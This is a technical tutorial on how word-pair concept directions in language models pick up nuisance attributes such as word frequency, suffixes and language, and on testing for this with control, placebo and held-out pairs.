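# Testing concept directions with pairs that change only a nuisance

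## Concept directions from word pairs and how other attributes get into them

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that represents one concept, such as male versus female or English versus French. Researchers project the model's internal vectors onto this direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in a text, or add the direction to those vectors to push the output towards the concept. The usual way to find a concept direction, which comes from the study of word embeddings, is to take pairs of words that differ in the concept, such as king and queen, subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and average the differences.

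The weakness of this method is that real word pairs rarely differ in only one attribute. "Actress" differs from "actor" in gender, but it also has the suffix "-ess". If the female words on a list are also mostly the rarer ones, the average difference points partly towards rarity, and averaging does not separate rarity from gender. A nuisance is an attribute other than the target concept that is liable to enter the direction. Contamination is the part of an estimated direction that comes from nuisances.

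### Vectors and scores

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) start from this prediction step in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model turns the text so far, x, into an embedding vector λ(x), and each candidate token y has a fixed unembedding vector γ(y). In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model they studied, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

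A word's score is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all words y′

The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

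The inner product of the context vector with the difference "queen minus king" equals the log odds of "queen" over "king". If "woman minus man" points the same way, one direction gives the log odds for both pairs, up to a scaling factor.

### From pairs to a direction

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. They treat it as a variable W, equal to 0 or 1, that depends on the context and affects the output word. They also order the two values, writing male⇒female, so that the sign of a score has a meaning. For this concept, changing W from 0 to 1 and keeping everything else fixed turns "man" into "woman" and "king" into "queen". These counterfactual pairs, or concept pairs for short, define the concept.

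Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

Under this definition, a direction represents W if, for every concept pair of words Y(0) and Y(1), the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of that direction. The log odds between the two words then equal the inner product of the context's vector with the direction, times a positive number that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues see such a direction as having an advantage over a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the model's vectors. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for language could absorb that correlation, but the direction from the pairs would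 not.

The argument holds for the definition, in which the two words of a pair differ in W and in nothing else. An estimate has to make do with the words that exist. The estimate is the mean difference over n pairs:

m = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

The lists are short, ranging from 4 to 63 word pairs across the study's 27 concepts, with 11 pairs for male⇒female. They include only words that form a single token, so "princess" is excluded because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess".

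Park and colleagues then scale m to length one, which requires choosing an inner product. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score unchanged but can change the angles between concept directions. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine these angles and gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product. Park and colleagues instead choose one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, which is called a causal inner product.

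To estimate one, they assume that if you draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. A word's being French, for example, should be little guide to whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. In effect, a direction along which words spread widely counts for less. The formula is a choice within a family. The orthogonality requirement leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions. The authors set them all to one and say they have no principle for doing so.

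Both the mean difference and this normalisation are still in use; *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies them to bilingual word pairs. All three original authors have since moved away from flat geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that closeness between vectors should reflect closeness between the output distributions, which rules out a flat space, and they derive a different way of steering. But they take the concept's direction as given and say it is unclear what makes a direction ideal. The question of what the pairs contribute to the average therefore arises under either geometry.

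### What else the average contains

Suppose that a word's vector is a sum of contributions from its attributes. With T(y) equal to 0 or 1 for the target concept and Nⱼ(y) for the amount of nuisance j, write

γ(y) = T(y)u + Σ Nⱼ(y)vⱼ + remainder

where u is the concept vector and vⱼ the vector of nuisance j. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses the same model with a single nuisance to generate synthetic data. Real vectors obey it only approximately, but it makes the bookkeeping plain. Within each concept pair T goes from 0 to 1, so u survives the subtraction whole. Averaging over the pairs gives

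m = u + Σ gⱼvⱼ + noise

and gⱼ is the average gap in nuisance j between the second words of the pairs and the first.

The noise comes from the peculiarities of individual words. It points in a different direction for each pair, so averaging over n pairs shrinks it by a factor of √n. An average gap in word frequency between the first and second words does not shrink. If the second word is rarer by 0.5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the estimated gap is 0.5 ± 0.30 with 11 pairs and 0.5 ± 0.03 with 1,100. Adding more pairs of the same sort therefore makes the estimate of the unwanted component more precise but does not remove it.

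How much an incidental difference affects the averaged direction depends largely on whether it recurs with the same sign across pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that a single pair can express several concepts at once. King and queen differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank as playing cards. Most of these extra differences have little effect on an average. The change from k to q does not recur in man/woman or son/daughter, so in a list of 11 pairs it has a weight of one eleventh. A suffix such as the one in "actress" may recur several times, which would give it more weight.

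Word frequency comes up more often. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted common gendered words in English Wikipedia. The last column of the table is the natural logarithm of the male count divided by the female count.

| Pair | Male word | Female word | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| he / she | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 1.21 |
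| man / woman | 443,881 | 236,954 | 0.63 |
| son / daughter | 541,828 | 294,043 | 0.61 |
| brother / sister | 287,544 | 179,511 | 0.47 |
| boy / girl | 124,326 | 141,616 | −0.13 |
| male / female | 181,471 | 282,159 | −0.44 |

The female word is more frequent in two of the six pairs, but the mean of the six log ratios is 0.39, so the male word is on average about one and a half times as frequent as its partner. Male⇒female therefore has a positive gap on an axis that runs from common words to rare ones.

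A gap in an attribute affects the concept direction only if the model's vectors encode that attribute, and they do encode frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single least-squares fit finds a vector d whose inner product with γ(y) closely matches the log frequency of y, up to a constant. This held in every model family tested (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), at sizes from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. The inner product of d with a list's mean difference therefore equals the list's average log-frequency gap, to the accuracy of the fit. If a model's training text had the same word frequencies as Wikipedia, the six pairs above would add 0.39 units of rarity to the gender direction.

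Word frequency can affect gender scores in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from its neighbours in text. Valentini and colleagues scored words by their average cosine similarity to eight female words minus that to eight male words, which is algebraically a projection onto a mean difference of length-normalised vectors. They then shuffled Wikipedia at random five times, which kept each word's frequency but removed its contexts, and with them any association with gender. Frequent words still scored as male under both of the training methods they tried, and they attributed this to the frequency gap between the two lists.

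In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) changed the frequency of "boy" by sampling the sentences containing it twice, then retrained the embeddings. The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for man–woman. The angles between the boy–girl difference and the other gender differences also changed. The effect is modest, but it came from changing how often one word occurs without changing the sentences around it.

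Two whole texts can differ in more unintended ways than two words can. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a simple example from image generation. A direction for age, built from prompts such as one with a young woman and one with an old man, also changes the gender of the person in the picture.

Earlier work on refusal in language models took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, object that any other difference between the two datasets can also enter the direction. They built pairs that share a template and differ in one slot, and the resulting directions steered the model Qwen3-4B more strongly than directions from unrelated datasets did. Their test questions came from the same templates, which may have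 given their directions an advantage, and the comparison does not identify which difference between the unrelated datasets weakened the other directions. Pairs that share a template can also still differ in more than the intended attribute. In one of their pairs, the harmful request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and the harmless one is for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan, so the topic changes along with the harmfulness.

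In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced topic as a nuisance by drawing about 90 percent of the example texts for ten concepts from a single cluster of topics. They computed each steering vector as the mean for the concept minus the average of all the class means, which is similar to the pairwise mean difference. The vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with natural topic proportions to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic component accounts for the loss.

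### An example on three axes

A small invented case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take three axes at right angles, each of unit length: gender, frequency (pointing towards rarer words) and connotation, the tone that a word carries apart from its meaning. The true concept vector is the gender axis, (1, 0, 0). In the list of concept pairs the female words are rarer than their male partners by 0.5 on average and differ from them in connotation by 0.3. Leaving out noise, the mean difference is

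m = (1, 0.5, 0.3)

Its length is √1.34, or about 1.158, and dividing by that gives the unit vector (0.864, 0.432, 0.259). This concept direction is 30 degrees from the gender axis, and a quarter of its squared length comes from the two nuisances. If two words have the same gender and connotation but one is a unit rarer, the rarer word scores 0.432 higher, which is half of what a change from male to female adds.

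The contamination is present even though the axes here are orthogonal, which is the best a causal inner product could achieve. An inner product determines how to measure angles between vectors, so it cannot remove a gap that is already in the vector.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Park and colleagues checked each concept direction by leaving out one word pair at a time, recomputing the mean difference from the remaining pairs, and projecting the left-out pair's difference onto it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much more closely than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part (bus, seats), so a concept can fail this check. Passing it is good evidence that the pairs have something in common beyond chance.

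But the held-out pairs share the gap. In the three-axis example, a typical held-out pair also differs by (1, 0.5, 0.3), so its projection is 1.158 on the contaminated direction and only 1 on the true gender axis. Random pairs don't expose the problem, because their second word is the more common one as often as the rarer one, and their projections centre on zero whatever the direction contains. The check could succeed even if gender had no direction in the model. If the mean difference were then (0, 0.5, 0.3), held-out pairs would still project to 0.583 on average, and random pairs to zero.

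High accuracy is no better as a safeguard, for a reason that Klein sets out in a few lines. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + aN, with 0 < a < 1

Under s₂, every item with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every item with T = 0 scores at most a, which is below 1. Both s₁ and s₂ therefore rank every positive item above every negative one, so both have an AUROC (the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one) of 1. Only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays fixed, but AUROC cannot distinguish the two scores, however much labelled data for T is used. Klein also finds this problem in real probes, whose responses to a nuisance differ several-fold despite matched accuracy.

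The three-axis direction is a score of the second kind. If frequency and connotation are also 0 or 1, the worst case is a common female word of neutral tone against a rare male word with the connotation. The female word scores 0.864, which is still higher than the male word's 0.432 + 0.259 = 0.691. Accuracy would begin to fall only if the nuisance weights together exceeded the weight of the concept, and by then more than half of a score could come from the wrong attributes.

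Park and colleagues tested their male⇒female direction by turning it into a steering vector and adding it to the context. After "Long live the", the most probable next word changed from "king" to "queen". A contaminated direction would have the same effect, because most of it is still gender. The researchers also measured the odds of "King" over "king", which did not change. This result is more informative because it is evidence against capitalisation in the gender direction, but it does not test for frequency, connotation or any other attribute.

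A control pair is two words that differ in a nuisance but not in the target concept, and the nuisance can be any that one can name. To test whether a gender direction also responds to word frequency, for example, a control pair could be two female words, one common and one rare. If the rarer word scores consistently higher over many such pairs, the direction responds to something other than gender, and the size of the difference measures how much.

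## Building pairs in which only the nuisance changes

Building a set of control pairs takes four steps: naming the attributes that could plausibly have entered the direction, writing pairs that differ in one of them, checking that nothing else important differs, and setting some pairs aside before looking at any scores. Checking is the hard step because control pairs, like concept pairs, are made of real words and sentences, which can differ in ways the writer didn't intend. For example, two words with different frequencies may also differ in tone, and a gender direction that responds to tone will then seem to respond to frequency.

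### Naming the nuisances

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, set out a procedure for the first step. They write for social scientists who use text embeddings to measure things like novelty or bias, and they object to naming a convenient geometric quantity after a social concept. Before any modelling, they want researchers to write a short definition of the concept and list its main nuisances, which for documents include topic, style, length, and venue or date. Researchers should also write down what does and does not count as evidence of the concept, and collect example texts that people agree are high, low or borderline. They should then run the whole measurement on these texts and ask independent experts which cues seem to drive the scores.

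The definition of a male⇒female direction has to specify how to treat words like "nurse", which can refer to a man or a woman but has a female stereotype. The stereotype is a nuisance if the direction is supposed to capture only the person's sex, but part of the target if it is supposed to capture associations with gender. The definition also has to specify whether grammatical gender counts, since the French word for "table" is feminine. We can't use control pairs to answer these questions, because we need the answers to know which pairs hold gender fixed.

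The expert check also applies here. One can score every word in the vocabulary and read the top and bottom of the ranking. If the words at the female end are mostly rare, or mostly end in "-ess", rarity and suffixes go on the list of candidates. The concept pairs can also suggest candidates, since their two columns are easy to compare on anything countable, such as frequency, length, number of tokens or capital letters. A zero gap between the columns is not a reason to drop an attribute, because its direction may still overlap with the concept's.

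### Word frequency

A frequency control pair needs two words with the same gender and nearly the same meaning, one common and one rare. Park and colleagues built a list of such pairs, but they used it to study frequent⇒infrequent as one of their 27 concepts, not as a control. They had ChatGPT-4 generate 32 pairs of common and uncommon synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Neither word refers to a man or a woman, so the pair could serve as a control for a gender direction.

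"Terrible" is rarer than "bad", but it is also worse, so the pair changes connotation as well as frequency. On the contaminated direction of the three-axis example, one unit of frequency adds 0.432 to a word's score and one unit of connotation adds 0.259. If the rare word of a control pair is one unit rarer and also differs by half a unit of connotation, the pair scores 0.56 instead of 0.432. If the connotation differs by 1.67 units the other way, the pair scores zero and the contamination goes unnoticed.

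Perfect synonyms are scarce, so it is more practical to choose pairs whose unwanted differences roughly cancel out across the list. "Superb" is rarer and stronger than "good", while "passable" is rarer and weaker. If a list has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its rare words are on average about as strong as its common ones. Rare words can also be more formal than common ones ("commence" and "begin") or less formal ("lad" and "boy"), and these differences can be balanced in the same way.

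Some gendered words are worth including, because frequency may affect them differently from neutral ones, but fewer suitable pairs are available. "Spouse" is a rarer near-synonym of "wife" but doesn't specify gender, so the pair is useless as a control. Replacing "girl" with "lass" keeps the gender but adds a regional flavour, as does replacing "boy" with "lad".

The single-token restriction limits the list further, because most rare words split into several tokens. The rarer words in the list are therefore just common enough to be in the vocabulary, as "terrible" is. The test covers a narrow range of frequencies, but the concept pairs are under the same restriction and so lie in a similar range.

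### Suffixes

If several concept pairs resemble actor/actress, the direction may respond to suffixed words in general. Control pairs can test this by adding a suffix to one word without changing gender. Park and colleagues' other concept lists contain 63 such pairs like "album" and "albums", 18 like "according" and "accordingly", 14 like "begin" and "beginner", and 11 like "agree" and "agreement".

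Each of these changes something besides the suffix. "Albums" changes the number, "accordingly" and "agreement" change the part of speech, and "beginner" turns an action into a person. Using several suffixes helps separate these explanations. If a gender direction responds to all four lists with the same sign, it is probably responding to suffixes or to word length. If it responds only to "begin" and "beginner", the change to a person is a more likely cause.

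The ending "-ess" needs its own pairs. "Fort" and "fortress" differ by a similar ending but not in gender, and "darkness" ends in the same three letters because of a different suffix, "-ness". Such pairs can show whether the direction responds to spelling, but they cannot isolate the suffix in "actress" and "lioness", because that suffix makes the words female. No English word combines the suffix, in that sense, with a male meaning, so suffix and gender cannot be separated causally and no clean control pair exists.

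Results for suffixes with a weaker link to gender are harder to interpret. For example, "-ette" means small in "kitchenette" but female in "usherette". If "kitchenette" scores as more female than "kitchen", the direction may have picked up a real association of the suffix with women. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the definition from the first step. It is safest to build most of the list from suffixes with no link to gender, such as the plural.

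### Language

When the nuisance is language, the natural unit is a set of four words, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". It contains two concept pairs, king/queen and roi/reine, which change only gender, and two control pairs, king/roi and queen/reine, which change only language. Half of the control pairs should be male and half female.

The effect of language may depend on gender. French marks gender on articles and adjectives, so a model might place French words further out on the gender axis. Suppose "king" lies at −1 and "queen" at +1, but "roi" lies at −1.2 and "reine" at +1.2. The step from "king" to "roi" is then −0.2, and the step from "queen" to "reine" is +0.2. A list with only male words would make French look male. With a balanced list, the average step is zero, but averaging the male and female pairs separately shows that French moves both groups outward.

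Translations also differ in frequency, and the difference is large in a model trained mostly on English. Park and colleagues put English at 90 percent of LLaMA-2's training tokens. Even if all the rest were French, a French word would appear in training only one-ninth as often as an English word that is equally common within its own language. That is a gap of 2.2 in natural logarithms, more than five times the average male–female gap of 0.39 in the Wikipedia counts. English⇒French pairs are therefore also frequent⇒infrequent pairs, so their result needs to be compared with that of the frequency controls.

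A French list of family words would also be more ambiguous on the female side. "Femme" means both "woman" and "wife", and "fille" means both "girl" and "daughter", while French has separate words for "man" and "husband" and for "boy" and "son".

Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 generate their language pairs too. The single-token restriction left 46 pairs for English⇒French, 35 each for French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, and 22 for German⇒Spanish. Their published examples show how easily something else changes along with the language:

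| Pair | What changes besides the language |
|---|---|
| April / avril | the capital letter |
| ami / Freund (friend) | the capital letter |
| année / año (year) | grammatical gender, from feminine to masculine |
| Arbeit / trabajo (work) | the capital letter, and grammatical gender from feminine to masculine |

The changes in grammatical gender may do little harm to a language direction if they go both ways across the list, but they are a serious fault in a control for gender, because the target may change. The capitalisation direction, lower⇒upper, had a non-trivial inner product with every language direction except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

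The single-token rule removes words that split, but it doesn't deal with tokens that are also pieces of other words. The French words "bas" and "est" also begin "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors reflect those uses too. Park and colleagues say that they could not handle this problem and that "it gives a lot of noise to our results". The rule can also unbalance a list of control pairs. If "roi" is a single token and "reine" is not, the rule removes queen/reine but keeps king/roi, so king/roi should be removed too.

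A bilingual dictionary can help with ambiguous words. To collect example contexts for another experiment, Park and colleagues kept only the pairs from the word2word lexicon in which each word was the other's top translation. If the top translation of "femme" is "woman", this rule discards the pair "wife" and "femme".

### Two attempts at better lists

Two later attempts to improve these lists show how hard it is. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, needed pairs that differ in one concept to test a theory of what a model learns from predicting the next token. They describe building such sentences as very difficult, "even for human annotators", and return to the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues with longer lists. Male⇒female has 52 pairs instead of 11, frequent⇒infrequent 86 instead of 32, and English⇒French 116 instead of 46. The extra pairs do not remove a recurring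 difference such as the greater intensity of rare synonyms, and Liu, Gong and colleagues hope that others will build more high-quality pairs.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, wrote 50 new pairs for each of 23 concepts, covering sentiment, toxicity, factuality, stance and intensity. They state that only the intended attribute changes within a pair, and that part of speech, word structure and frequency are controlled. Several of their examples contradict this. For factual⇒nonfactual they pair "oxygen" with "magic-power", a simple word with a compound. For rude⇒polite they pair "shut up" with "please speak", which also turns a demand for silence into a request to talk. The pair "idiot" and "friend" replaces an insult with a word for a relationship. A direction from such pairs may still be useful, but it needs control pairs as much as directions from older pairs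 do.

*Concept Component Analysis* also calls the original 27 concepts clean and expert-curated. But ChatGPT-4 generated the lists for eight of them, including frequency and language, and Park and colleagues themselves reported the noise.

Liu and colleagues avoid the single-token rule in one of their tests. They run each word through the model as text and take the vector at its last token, so they don't have to leave out "princess". But if the tokenizer splits "princess", they take its vector at a fragment, whereas they may take the one for "prince" at a whole word. The number of tokens then becomes another nuisance that needs its own control pairs.

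### Edited sentences

Some nuisances, such as topic, negation and the writer's point of view, are properties of whole texts rather than single words. A direction derived from pairs of texts needs control pairs made of texts. Sentences also make clear which sense of a word is meant, but they make it easier to change something else by accident.

Park and colleagues give a formal condition for a pair of contexts that differ in one concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". With the roles exchanged, it applies to a control pair. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the context vectors before and after the edit, N the nuisance and T the target. The edit should change the probability of N but satisfy

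P(T = 1 | N, λ₁) = P(T = 1 | N, λ₀)

Once the value of the nuisance is known, the edit must make no further difference to the target or to any other concept that can vary independently of the nuisance. Nobody can check a sentence against all possible concepts, and the researchers say that prompt pairs meeting this condition are hard to find in practice. They avoided the problem by deriving their steering vectors from word pairs.

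Klein used edited texts, with four main combinations of target and nuisance. One source, CEBaB, is a set of restaurant reviews for which crowd workers had already written edited versions. For the other sources, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the edits.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Pairs judged | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
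| BiasBios biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | first person | 1,083 | 68% |

In the biographies, the instructions allowed the model to swap only pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name. In the Amazon reviews, the model proposed replacements for particular phrases, such as "fails" for "doesn't work", and a program inserted them by exact match, leaving the rest of the review unchanged. The program also rejected any edit that changed more than 35 percent of the words. The model could decline to make an edit, and did so most often when a review had no natural place for an "I". It therefore added the first person less often than it removed it, and Klein reports additions and removals separately.

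### How well the checks work

Two language models, gpt-oss-120b and a model from the Qwen family, then judged every pair. They received the two texts in random order and were not told which one had been edited or which attribute was supposed to change. A pair passed only if both judges found that the nuisance had changed, the target had not, and the edit had caused no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, a word list checked the nuisance because the judges had missed real changes in a pilot. The judges also had to find the opinion equally strong in both versions of each review.

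The acceptance rates largely reflect how far one attribute can be changed in a text without changing the other. Changing "he" to "she" in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the occupation, but removing negation tends to affect the opinion in a text because negation is part of how people express opinions. In a fifth setting, Klein swapped the names of religious and sexual groups in online comments, with toxicity as the target. Both judges accepted only 13 percent of the swaps in one direction and 29 percent in the other. A comment that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, for example, makes a different claim if the couple is straight. Klein left this setting out of the main comparison.

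CEBaB makes it possible to compare the judges with people, because five crowd workers labelled the opinions in every review. On 529 pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of the workers 92 percent of the time, about as often as a single worker agreed with the other four. The Qwen judge agreed in 77 to 84 percent of cases. Together the judges rejected 84 percent of the edits that had failed according to the workers, which raised the share of correct pairs from 83 to 94 percent. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, so the remaining pairs may be simpler texts than the full set.

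Klein also planted known errors in edits that both judges had already accepted, 50 for each type of error in each setting. This shows which faults get through:

| Planted error | Share that both judges still accepted |
|---|---|
| opinion reversed | 6–8% |
| occupation changed | 0% |
| text garbled | 0–10% |
| opinion made stronger or weaker | 16–18% |
| male and female cues mixed | 18% |
| minor fact changed | 52–88% |

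The rule deliberately allows small changes of meaning, which explains the last row. The row on strength matters more, because gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58 to 68 percent of those errors and the Qwen judge caught most of them. gpt-oss-120b had also written the edits, but that probably doesn't fully explain its leniency, since it was also the more lenient judge on the human-written CEBaB edits. A second judge from another model family is clearly worth having.

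Some faulty edits passed this filter. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 accepted Amazon edits, 50 for negation and 50 for the first person. They rated 12 and 22 percent of the negation edits as wrong (6 and 11 edits), and 2 and 14 percent of the first-person edits. An edit counted as wrong if it changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or if it broke the text, so the share that changed the opinion itself is smaller. The sample is small, and no human has checked these ratings.

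Most faults in the negation edits occurred where the model added a negation, usually by replacing a word with a weaker phrase, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". Removing a negation can make the opinion stronger, since "bad" is harsher than "not good". In both cases the version with the negation is milder, so including both kinds of edit does not cancel the fault. A sentiment direction may respond to such a pair because the sentiment has changed.

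The easiest way to check one's own control pairs is to have people read a random sample without knowing which text in each pair was edited. Klein's code produces such a sample, with 25 pairs for each dataset and type of edit.

### Placebo pairs

Almost any change to a text moves its score a little. Testing whether a nuisance has an effect beyond this requires placebo pairs, which differ in neither the target nor the nuisance being tested. For the frequency pair "begin" and "commence", a suitable placebo is "begin" and "start", two common words with the same meaning. Klein made placebo texts by replacing neutral words with synonyms.

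Placebo edits should be the same size as control edits, because larger edits move the score further for reasons unrelated to the nuisance. Suppose each replaced word shifts the score by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The total shift from replacing k words then has standard deviation σ√k. If the control edits replace 12 words and the placebo edits replace 2, the control edits will typically change the score √6, or about 2.4, times as much, even when the nuisance has no effect. The random shifts average out if their signs are kept, so the mismatch mainly distorts comparisons of absolute changes.

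Klein's placebos have this problem on CEBaB, as Klein acknowledges. The crowd workers rewrote what a review said about the food, while the placebos changed only a few words. A better match would be a rewrite of similar length about something unrelated, such as the parking. For single words, one can choose placebo pairs whose difference vectors are about as long as those of the control pairs.

It also helps if the two edits are of the same kind. In the setting with group names, some placebos changed "Christian" to "Protestant". This replaces one group name with another but leaves the nuisance, a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people, unchanged, so it is a closer comparison than swapping in a synonym elsewhere in the comment.

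Placebo pairs need checking too. The Qwen judge flagged a loss of fluency in about half of the CEBaB placebos, whereas gpt-oss-120b flagged it in 8 percent. An awkward synonym may move the score because it makes the sentence odd, and the placebo change is then too large to use as a baseline.

### Holding pairs back

The last step is to divide the pairs into a development set and a final test set before computing any scores. The development set is for revising the instructions, discarding bad types of pairs and, later, estimating the nuisance direction to remove it. The test needs separate pairs because removing the average difference of a set of control pairs from a concept direction makes the average score of those same pairs zero by construction. The number of pairs each set needs depends on how small a contamination the test should detect.

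Klein wrote the editing instructions for the Amazon reviews using 100 reviews per nuisance, then froze the instructions before the full run. The CEBaB data were split by family, so that an original review and its rewrites fell into the same part. The equivalent for word pairs is to put all pairs that share a word in the same part.

The control pairs should also not share words with the concept pairs. Write ε for the remainder of a word's vector, the part that its attributes do not explain. If king/queen is one of n concept pairs, the mean difference contains (ε_queen − ε_king)/n. The control pair king/roi contains ε_roi − ε_king. If the remainders of different words are unrelated, the inner product of these two terms is on average

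‖ε_king‖² / n

This is positive whether or not the direction contains any language component. The pair queen/reine gives −‖ε_queen‖²/n. A balanced list therefore roughly cancels the error, but a list with only male words would wrongly show the direction responding to French. With 11 concept pairs, the term can be large enough to matter. The simplest solution is to recompute the concept direction without any word that appears in a control pair.

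## Projecting the control pairs and scoring the result

Scoring a set of control pairs takes four steps. Let c be the concept direction, scaled to length one, and let a and b be the two words in each control pair, where b has more of the nuisance. For word frequency, the nuisance is rarity, so b is the rarer word.

1. Subtract the vectors of each pair: dᵢ = γ(bᵢ) − γ(aᵢ).
2. Take the inner product with the concept direction: sᵢ = ⟨c, dᵢ⟩.
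3. Average over the n pairs: s̄ = (1/n) Σ sᵢ.
4. Divide by Δ, the score gap that a change in the concept alone produces.

The result, s̄/Δ, is the nuisance shift. It is 0 if changing the nuisance does not change the average score, and 1 if it moves the score as far as changing the concept does. Klein uses the same measure for edited texts, with the model's internal vectors for the two texts in place of γ.

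In the three-axis example, c is (0.864, 0.432, 0.259). A control pair that differs only in frequency, by (0, 1, 0), scores 0.432, and a pair that differs only in gender, by (1, 0, 0), scores 0.864. The nuisance shift is the ratio of these scores, 0.432/0.864 = 0.5. It doesn't depend on the length of c, because doubling c would double both scores.

The shift depends on the unit of the nuisance. Language has a natural unit, since a word is either English or French, but frequency has none. If control pairs one unit apart give a shift of 0.5, pairs two units apart would give a shift of 1 on the same direction. It is best to divide the shift by the pairs' average gap in log frequency and report the shift per unit. Multiplying this by the frequency differences that will occur in use gives the shift to expect there. With natural logarithms, a word that is 20 times rarer is 3 units rarer, so its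 shift is 1.5, and a rare male word would score higher on this direction than a common female one.

### A gap that contains the nuisance

Projecting the concept pairs themselves overestimates Δ in the example, because the female words in those pairs are also rarer and part of their higher score comes from rarity. The pairs' average difference is (1, 0.5, 0.3), which scores 1.158. Dividing the nuisance shift by this inflated Δ gives 0.432/1.158 = 0.37, which is too small.

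The error grows with the contamination. Suppose frequency is the only nuisance, its axis is orthogonal to gender, and the female words are rarer by g on average. The direction is then proportional to (1, g). The true nuisance shift is g, but using the gap from the concept pairs gives g/(1 + g²).

| Frequency gap g in the concept pairs | True nuisance shift | Shift with the gap from the same pairs |
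|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.24 |

The last column never exceeds 0.5. A direction that responds four times as strongly to frequency as to gender looks cleaner than one that responds half as strongly to frequency as to gender.

Klein avoids this by measuring the gap on test texts in which the target and the nuisance are uncorrelated. The texts fall into four cells, one for each combination of the two attributes, and Klein weights the cells so that the nuisance is equally common with and without the target. For the gender direction, the equivalent is a pool in which rare words make up the same share of the male words as of the female words. Rarity then adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in the subtraction, leaving a gap of 0.864.

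The frequency gap between the words in each pair only needs to average zero across pairs. In the Wikipedia counts, the log ratio is 0.47 for brother/sister and −0.44 for male/female, so the two nearly cancel. Two pairs are too few for a stable average, but a longer list of held-out concept pairs can be balanced in the same way.

A pool that is balanced for frequency can still be unbalanced for something else. If the female words keep their 0.3 difference in connotation, the gap is 0.942 and the nuisance shift is 0.46. To check the denominator, one can score pairs that change only the target, which should come out at about 1 after the division. Klein did this on the restaurant reviews with edits that changed only the opinion of the service, and they scored between 0.84 and 1.19 on the most accurate probes.

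The ratio is unreliable when the direction barely separates the two values of the concept, because Δ is then close to zero, so small errors in it change the ratio a lot. Klein therefore left out probes whose AUROC was more than 0.05 below the best. An alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the scores among texts with the same target and nuisance. This ranked the probes in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.87.

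Klein's results give an idea of the sizes to expect. The table covers probes trained on texts in which the nuisance agreed with the target 90 percent of the time, and includes only those whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best probe's.

| Target and nuisance | Nuisance shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Nuisance shift, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
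| surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| negative opinion, first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
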